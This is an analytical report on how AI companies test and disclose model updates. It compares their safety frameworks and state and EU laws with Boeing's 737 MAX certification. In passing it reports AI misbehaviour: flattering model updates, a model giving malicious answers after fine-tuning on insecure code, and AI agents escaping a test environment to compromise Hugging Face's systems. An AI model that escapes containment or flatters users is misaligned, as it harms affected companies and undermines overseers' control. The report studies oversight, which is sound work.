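Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting the framework itself, because models were approaching or reaching its "critical" thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated its Astra model, the first to receive that rating, Critical for cybersecurity, and still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. The post also described safeguards for that level, but OpenAI published them two days before the system card of the first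 model that needed them, which left outsiders little time to question whether they were enough.

The frameworks also cover only the most severe dangers. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, mainly through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks and said other policies would address it. Nine days later it began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Persuasion tests would probably have missed the flattery, because OpenAI was worried about political manipulation. An update can change how a model treats millions of people without coming near any of the frameworks' triggers.

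### When a rival is less careful

All three companies have said that competitors' actions may affect their own safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

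Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further in one respect, because it no longer promises to keep risk at an acceptable level on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. It now makes promises that depend on its rivals' position:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
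- If every rival at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their protection and delay until it does.
- If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

In the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had based important decisions on.

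Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is plausible, and the company stated the change openly. But a promise that a company can drop because of competition is least reliable when commercial pressure is high. Each company also judges for itself how careful its rivals are, based on what those rivals choose to publish.

### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It was Google's most capable model, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a longer technical report later.

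Members of the public using the free version got the same model whether or not Google called it experimental, though the label makes sense when only a few testers have access. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases covered by their agreement. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking similar commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping those commitments.

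On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The next day OpenAI published the framework that covers "every frontier model" it plans to release. The company promises public results for "major deployments" but does not define either phrase precisely.

The decision was defensible by the framework's criteria. GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o but weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a full card. If o3 was safe enough, a less capable model was unlikely to be more useful to someone making a weapon. But this reasoning covers only what a model can do. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, soon reported that GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to give malicious answers after further training on insecure code. A card comparing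 the two models' behaviour could have helped customers choose between them.

### How long the tests take

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3 before its planned launch, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported OpenAI's reply that automation had allowed it to strike "a good balance". OpenAI had made the same case in its framework, saying that it was releasing improved models more often and so needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were still sound.

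Automated tests can repeat in hours what people once did in weeks, but they cannot replace a person who tries something nobody had thought of. The Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra for testing on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation sent OpenAI preliminary findings after four days. One early version, tested with the separate filtering software turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, a week after receiving the updated versions and four days before the launch.

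This is good evidence that three weeks can be enough to find and correct a fault. The versions with full safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so the fault was in a second line of defence. There would have been much less time to fix it if it had been found in the last week.

### The same model with more computing power

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), a post about the release, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks. The post reported no knowledge of any safety tests of Pro, and a later update added that Pro models had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro in 2025.

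OpenAI explained that GPT-5 Pro was GPT-5 Thinking with a setting that runs more computation in parallel, and it relied on the Thinking model's results for both. If the weights are the same, Pro has learned nothing that Thinking has not, but more attempts can make a large practical difference. If a model solves a hard problem one time in five and software can recognise a correct solution, eight parallel attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

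OpenAI's own framework accounts for this by calling for tests at the most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. If the company tested GPT-5.4 Thinking that way, the results cover Pro well enough, whatever the product is called, and OpenAI could have told readers so in one sentence of the card. If it did not, it departed from its own method.

### Point releases in late 2026

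A point release changes the model number after the decimal point, which suggests a modest revision, but OpenAI published a complete system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, the day of the launch, has sections on dangerous abilities, safeguards and the company's own internal use of the models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity but rated only Astra High for speeding up AI development.

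OpenAI has also begun to report on smaller changes. Its *Deployment safety* page lists additions to existing cards for October 2026 updates of two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, and for GPT-6.1 Terra. Customers can now look up the kind of change that might have come with no safety document in 2025, though OpenAI still chooses which updates get an addition.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on time, on 3 September, but amended it six days later. The revised text explains that not observing a fault in tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI recorded the amendment in a change log, which was good practice, but anyone who relied on the card before then had read a less cautious version.

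### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any further training. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying.

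Developers with less than $500 million in revenue face lighter reporting duties and need not publish a safety framework, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the state's frontier AI bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says a company that already puts the required information in a system card has complied. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of the risks of internal model use, normally every three months. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether they are following their frameworks. Anthropic, which supported the bill, noted that companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

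The legislature did not define "substantially modified", but required each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. This is stricter than a voluntary promise, because a company that ignores its own published test can end up in court, where the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. It is much weaker than the arrangement for aircraft, in which the FAA makes the final decision, because each company writes and applies its own test. A company can set a high threshold and comply without reporting modifications that fall below it.

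New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed that June would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that replaced the ban with a duty to disclose, which brought the law close to California's. New York's law gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

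The federal government may still override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to draft national legislation to replace them. The order cannot itself repeal a state law. Federal officials have also influenced at least one release informally. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, although no statute required it to agree.

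### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Signatories assess a model's risks, explain in a Model Report why those risks are acceptable, and send the report to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template showing how a single company framework could satisfy both the code and California's law.

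A signatory must update its report when it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both laws, gives as examples further training that materially changes a model's abilities, a new connection to other systems that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month.

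The last exception avoids wasted work on a model that is about to be replaced. It also rewards fast release cycles, because a company whose next model is always nearly ready can keep postponing reassessment of the one people are using. The new model will need its own assessment, which limits the damage if customers switch to it promptly.

OpenAI wrote these rules on updates for models subject to the EU law and gave no separate test for what counts as "substantially modified" under California law. It says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, to see whether the model needs a full assessment. This is a sensible way to handle unexpected increases, though "may" does not commit OpenAI to running the tests.

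Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on that developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, far more than most customers could afford. The Commission generally treats later versions that the original developer builds from the same large training run as the same model, so the developer keeps one report up to date, and a new name does not by itself require another.

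### One update, two tests

Larch 4 is an invented model from a company that has signed the EU code. The company tested it fully on 1 February. On 1 June, after four months of further training, the company releases Larch 4.1. On automated tests of dangerous skills, it improves by as much as it would with 2.5 times the effective compute. The update also lets Larch send emails from users' accounts without asking. Larch 4.2, released on 15 July, adds a further gain equivalent to 1.7 times the effective compute, and no new connections.

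| Release | Numerical rule, as at Anthropic in 2025 | EU code, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch 4.1 | No full tests: 2.5 is below 4, and four months is below six | Probably a new assessment, because access to email could materially increase the risk |
| Larch 4.2 | Full tests: 2.5 × 1.7 is 4.25 times the effective compute since February | Depends on whether the company considers the gain material |

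The numerical rule would not require testing for the email connection in June, the change that would worry most people, because its triggers do not measure what a model is connected to. Testing would happen only at the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion. In July the rule would require testing for a gain that looks modest next to the previous version. Under the code, a conscientious reviewer would flag the email connection, but a reviewer under pressure could decide in July that the June assessment still holds. A company that followed both rules would test fully both times, at roughly twice the cost, and could still fail to notice if Larch had started to flatter its users.

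### Changes approved in advance

American medical device regulation offers another way to handle frequent updates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review a change to a device before it reaches patients if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first judges whether it could. Under this rule, a manufacturer whose software improves with new data would have to either apply repeatedly for review or never improve the product.

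In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The provision was part of the same spending law that excused the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 from modern cockpit alerts. The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- **The changes:** a specific list of what the manufacturer intends to alter.
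- **The method:** the data it will use, how it will train the software further, the tests and pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users.
- **The effects:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

Once the FDA has authorised a device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Suppose a program finds 90 per cent of strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow further training on images from new brands of scanner, provided that the updated program still finds at least 90 per cent on a fixed set of test scans from every brand and raises no more false alarms than before. If it finds 88 per cent, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again to make the program look for tumours as well.

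The plan gives the manufacturer a reason to be open. Under the usual rule, describing a change as significant brings delay and expense, but under a plan, a manufacturer that fully describes its future changes can make them quickly. The manufacturer also sets the pass marks before it has seen the results or announced a launch date. It still runs the tests itself, so the FDA relies on its records and on inspections to know that it followed the plan.

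A plan of this kind would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The FDA can set a pass mark for finding strokes because the device has one stated purpose, but a chatbot has no fixed list of uses and can change in ways its developer did not foresee. Parts of the approach would still transfer. The most useful may be the duty to consider changes in combination, since each adjustment in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own.

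## Hiding novelty and advertising novelty: how far the two industries' incentives match

An approved change plan gives a medical device maker a reason to describe its changes fully, whereas Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as nothing new. AI companies seem to be in a different position from both. They sell each model as an advance on the last, and customers would have little reason to switch to a model described as much the same as the old one. On this view, AI companies gain by advertising novelty and have little in common with Boeing, which gained by hiding it.

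That contrast is too simple, because Boeing advertised novelty as well. It chose which claim to stress according to who was listening.

### What Boeing told airlines and the FAA

Boeing sold the MAX to airlines on its fuel savings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. It stressed to the FAA how similar the plane was to the earlier 737 NG. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in May 2014, before a briefing on pilot training, Mark Forkner told a colleague that Boeing wanted to "emphasize how similar the MAX will be to the NG". In November 2016 he wrote that the programme had directed his team not to create differences, and added, "This is what we sold to the regulators". Three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing was still telling the FAA's training group (the AEG) that MCAS made no difference to what pilots needed to know.

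An AI company also has several audiences, and it could make a different claim to each.

| Audience | Boeing and the 737 MAX | A company releasing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers comparing products | New engines and lower fuel bills | Higher scores and new abilities |
| Customers who must adapt | A short course and no simulator | An easy switch from the last version |
| People judging the risk | MCAS is an addition to speed trim | No more dangerous than models already assessed |

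The right-hand column is a hypothesis. Its last row matters most for safety and can be checked against the companies' own documents.

### Five model releases

| Release | Claim of improvement | Claim about risk or ability | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" | No significant increase in safety risk | Partly |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Better than some existing models, especially at programming | "Not a frontier model" | Yes |
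| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | An upgrade to Opus 4, with larger improvements to follow | Not "notably more capable" | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's most capable model, with "a striking leap" in scores | Too risky for general release | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | Somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests | Does not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview | Partly |

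GPT-4.1, released without a system card, is the clearest case in favour. AllSides (2025) reported that OpenAI was promoting the model's programming scores at the time. When the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it argued that the model introduced no "new modalities or ways of interacting", according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI thus told customers mostly about what was new in the model, while citing its similarity to earlier models to defend the missing safety report.

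The two claims can both be true. OpenAI (2025) made both about GPT-4.5 in the same introduction, and a model can know more about history without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon. Similarly, the MAX did burn less fuel and did have a familiar cockpit. Boeing deceived people by leaving out information about MCAS. A difference in emphasis is a reason to look for a similar omission, but it is not evidence of one.

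Anthropic told both audiences that Opus 4.1 was a modest change. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so company policy required no new tests, but Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated ones. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Mowshowitz approved, saying there has to be some threshold below which a company can skip a full round of tests.

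Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that AI companies play down novelty for their safety audience. Anthropic (2026) used the words "striking leap" in the system card, where readers look for risks. It then kept the model from general release because of its cybersecurity abilities, although, according to a summary titled *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, its safety policy did not require this.

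A high danger rating can also help sell a model, since a security firm might read a warning about its hacking ability as a recommendation. The temptation to understate the danger is probably strongest when a high rating would delay a launch or require expensive safeguards, and weaker once the safeguards are ready.

### Choosing what to compare with

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, but most customers had never been able to use Mythos Preview. They had been using the previous Opus, and Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat better than that model on most of the cybersecurity tests. A model can therefore be weaker than one the company has withheld and still give the public new abilities.

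Boeing tried something similar when it proposed an NG with some of the MAX's new systems as the base aircraft. Anthropic was open about both comparisons. It also tested Opus 4.8 for chemical, biological and other severe risks, and judged those risks low given its safeguards. The main difference is that no outsider could reject Anthropic's choice, as the AEG could reject Boeing's.

Comparing a cheaper model with the developer's top model is less troubling. Anthropic says in its *Transparency Hub* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests. A weaker model adds little danger if customers can already use a stronger one with similar safeguards.

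Critics also objected to the wording of the Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic had changed its description of the most serious biological threat from a model that could significantly help an attacker to one that could replace scarce, world-leading experts. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic called this a "clarification" in the card but a revision in the policy. "Revision" is more accurate, because the new threshold is harder to reach. Calling the change a clarification resembles the Boeing employees' plan to describe MCAS as "revised speed trim", but Anthropic published both texts, so a reader could find the discrepancy.

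Another LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, found reassurances in the card that its evidence did not fully support. For example, the author thought Anthropic had said too little about the model's weaker resistance to attacks when operating a computer. The author did not conclude that the model was unsafe.

Five releases from two companies are far too few to show how common any of this is, but they suggest that AI companies sometimes have Boeing's reason to minimise a change and do not always act on it.

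### Customers who want nothing to change

Airlines wanted a new aircraft that their pilots could fly like the old one. Many business customers want much the same from an AI model, because a company that has built a product on one version must check that the product still works on the next.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft replies to customers and keeps 2,000 test letters for checking new versions. Software can grade 1,800 of the replies, and employees spend six minutes on each of the other 200, which takes 20 hours. Correcting the model's instructions takes another 60 hours. If 10,000 companies do the same, they spend 800,000 hours, or 100,000 working days, on one new version. That is five times the 20,000 pilot-days that the imaginary airline with 10,000 pilots would need for Level D training.

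On these invented figures, adapting to an AI update could cost as much in total as retraining pilots. But that cost is spread over thousands of customers, at ten working days each, and few of them could negotiate a payment like the $1 million per aircraft that Boeing promised Southwest. They can keep using an older snapshot for a while, skip some of the tests, or move to a competitor. The AI company has a reason to tell them the switch will be easy, and a customer who believes this may test less. Boeing's promise of a short course had a similar effect on airlines, although the FAA still had to approve the training.

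People who use chatbots for company or advice can want a model to stay the same for a different reason. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Some users had built their work around the old model, and others described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

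This pressure does not always favour safety. An insurer that demands a stable model protects its customers from untested behaviour, but some of GPT-4o's admirers wanted to keep its warmth, and OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. Boeing's managers could at least argue that familiar controls prevented mistakes, whereas a chatbot may feel familiar partly because it agrees with its user.

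When users want a model to stay the same, an AI company also has a reason to make real changes look small. If users are likely to protest, the company may prefer to alter the model gradually under the same name, which makes each change harder for outsiders to identify.

### When understating a change pays

A simple model helps compare the two industries' incentives. Let *S* be what a company saves by understating a change, *p* the chance that someone discovers the understatement, and *L* what the discovery would cost the company. Understating the change is profitable when *S* is greater than *p* × *L*.

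The Boeing figures below are illustrative. The saving is the $243.6 million that Boeing admitted gaining, the loss is its $18.6 billion estimate for the grounding, and the 1 per cent chance is a guess. The AI figures are all invented and describe a company that skips a round of tests on an update and later has to withdraw it.

| | Boeing | AI update |
|---|---|---|
| Saving (*S*) | $243.6 million | $5 million |
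| Chance of discovery (*p*) | 1% | 90% |
| Loss if discovered (*L*) | $18.6 billion | $3 million |
| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | $186 million | $2.7 million |
| Does understating pay? | Yes | Yes |

Boeing would have broken even by concealing the changes if the chance of discovery had been 1.3 per cent. At 2 per cent, the expected loss would have been $372 million, and honesty would have been cheaper. The real loss was also larger than the estimate. Aerospace Testing International reported that 40 per cent of regular travellers in Boeing's own research were unwilling to fly on the MAX.

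The chance of discovery hardly matters to the AI company, because the loss would be smaller than the saving even if discovery were certain. Users often notice a fault within days, and the company can restore the old version in about a day. More outside testing would do little to deter this company unless discovery cost it more, through fines, refunds or lost customers. If the fault also drove away customers worth $10 million, the expected loss would rise to $11.7 million and skipping the tests would no longer pay.

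The Boeing column treats the discovery of a deception and the grounding of an aircraft as one event, but they were separate, and the dangerous design caused most of the loss. A better model includes the fine for deception and the extra chance of a grounding that the deception creates. If Boeing had a 10 per cent chance of paying the $487.2 million in criminal penalties, the expected cost would be $48.7 million, leaving $194.9 million of the saving. Deceiving the AEG would then have paid only if it raised the chance of an $18.6 billion grounding by less than about one percentage point. The deception did add risk, because telling the AEG about the 2016 redesign might have led someone to ask about the single sensor, but nobody can say how much.

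The rarest dangers of AI look more like Boeing's case. A company that underestimates how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon may see no sign of its mistake for years, and the harm could then be enormous. The company would not bear all of that harm, since it cannot pay out more than it is worth. This further weakens its incentive to avoid the mistake, because that incentive depends on the company's own loss and not the public's.

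The people making the decision may not make this calculation at all. Boeing's employees often wrote about the cost of training, but in their best-known messages they did not weigh it against the cost of a crash. Forkner expected to be blamed if regulators did not accept Level B training, but he would not have had to pay for a grounding.

### Who has compared the 737 MAX with AI

Some early comparisons were with self-driving cars. Quartz's *Trust in self-driving cars may crash after Boeing* argued that the public now had to ask whether it could trust the companies and regulators as well as the technology. The Quint's *Boeing & Uber Crashes Suggest Safety Depends on Corporate Promises* compared the Ethiopian crash with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car had struck in Arizona a year earlier.

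Other papers draw engineering lessons from MCAS. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that systems need several sensors and automation that people can override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no safety decision should rest on one unchecked data source. This is good advice, but it does not explain why Boeing accepted the single sensor or limited what it told the AEG.

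A third group concentrates on oversight. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes how the FAA let manufacturers choose and manage the employees who checked compliance on its behalf. In one year, an inspector responsible for nearly 400 of these employees reviewed the work of nine. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time of the paper and later co-founded Anthropic.

Clark and Hadfield proposed that governments set safety goals and license independent private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. They imagined applying this to Boeing through a start-up that would guarantee that an aircraft was safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly it within a day of study. That goal is close to Boeing's limit of 16 hours of Level B training, and it would give the start-up a reason to find that a day was enough. Clark and Hadfield did warn that without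 strong government supervision, private regulators might compete by lowering their standards, as credit-rating agencies had.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues for independent auditors, saying that Boeing had certified 96 per cent of the MAX's parts itself. The FAA insists that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft. They disagree largely about what "certify" means, since Boeing's employees did much of the checking but the FAA issued the certificate.

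The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) makes the most direct comparison of the two industries' motives. It argues that executives who sincerely care about safety may still take shortcuts when a launch date is near, and that these shortcuts become habits. Its statement that AI safety "is not legislated" is out of date now that California and the European Union have laws on it.

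The fullest treatment is *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026). "Normalization of deviance" comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and describes how an organisation comes to accept a dangerous practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this in both Boeing and AI companies: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, information that fails to reach the people who need it, and regulators who grow too close to the companies they regulate.

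The comparison by audience, the parallel between Boeing's choice of the NG and Anthropic's choice of Mythos Preview, and the break-even calculations are original to this report, and no one outside it has reviewed them.

### Objections and replies

**Boeing deceived a regulator that has no equivalent in AI.** No agency decides how much a chatbot's users must learn before using a new version, so an AI company could not commit Boeing's crime in the same form. AI companies still face commercial pressure to avoid new tests, but they can usually save that money without deceiving anyone, because they decide for themselves whether an update needs testing.

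California and the EU's AI Office now also have officials whom an AI company could mislead. *Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes a licensing process, based on the FAA's type certificate, for any model whose planned training exceeds a large amount of computation. An approval regime would bring more scrutiny, but it would also give companies Boeing's reason to describe a new model as an old one. A threshold based on computation alone would also miss a rewritten system prompt, which uses no training computation.

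**AI companies don't know what they are failing to disclose.** The largest difference between the two cases is that Boeing could look up what MCAS did, but OpenAI had no such record of how its GPT-4o update would behave. Barkett and colleagues argue that this makes AI more worrying, because nobody can correct a fault that nobody can see. They may be right, but the added danger doesn't make the two companies' conduct alike.

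A better reply is that a company can choose to remain ignorant. Tests cost money and delay a launch, so a company can skip them and avoid learning about problems. It can also have a warning without knowing that something is wrong, as OpenAI did when its testers were uneasy. An honest company in that position can still disclose what it did not test. Ignorance and concealment were also mixed at Boeing, where the chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor.

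The harm from AI is spread out. A worse chatbot may give millions of people slightly worse advice without any single event that would lead a regulator to withdraw it, whereas after each MAX crash investigators could recover the flight recorders and work out what had happened. This makes the consequences in the two industries less comparable, but it strengthens the worry about incentives, because a company loses less from harm that nobody can trace to it.

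AI can also cause a single, identifiable event. Barkett and colleagues cite a report OpenAI published in August 2026 on an incident the month before, in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the breach affected another company, it would have been much harder to keep quiet than a change in a model's tone.

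Vaughan argued that organisations drift into unsafe practices. She was replying to what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the cost of breaking a safety rule and decide to break it. If she is right, most of the people involved do not make a break-even calculation. The calculation can still be useful because it shows which behaviour the situation rewards, and a company that drifts will probably drift in that direction. The 2013 plan to play down MCAS, however, was at least partly deliberate, since the employees wrote down their reasons.

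Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot yet show that AI companies are drifting. Researchers might also leave a company, and its safety policy might also change repeatedly, if the company were learning. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. Anthropic's 2026 policy has both kinds of reason behind it. The company dropped its numerical triggers because of doubts about the tests, and weakened its promises to delay because of competition.

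Aviation has mostly succeeded at safety. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) puts a US airline passenger's risk of dying on board at less than 1 in 98 million. It attributes this partly to a system that lets anyone in aviation report problems anonymously and without punishment. A comparison based only on the 737 MAX treats one of the industry's worst failures as typical.

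Will Hunt, a researcher at Berkeley, reached a similarly favourable view after interviewing aviation experts about their industry's adoption of AI. His 2020 report found "limited evidence" of a race to the bottom on safety, according to the university's announcement, reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Gupta (2020), summarising the report, described a gentle race to the top in which companies first try AI on tasks such as predicting maintenance before using it for flight controls. Hunt studied companies that are strictly regulated and whose crashes are visible to customers. His findings suggest that competition need not lower standards under those conditions, which most AI companies do not yet face.
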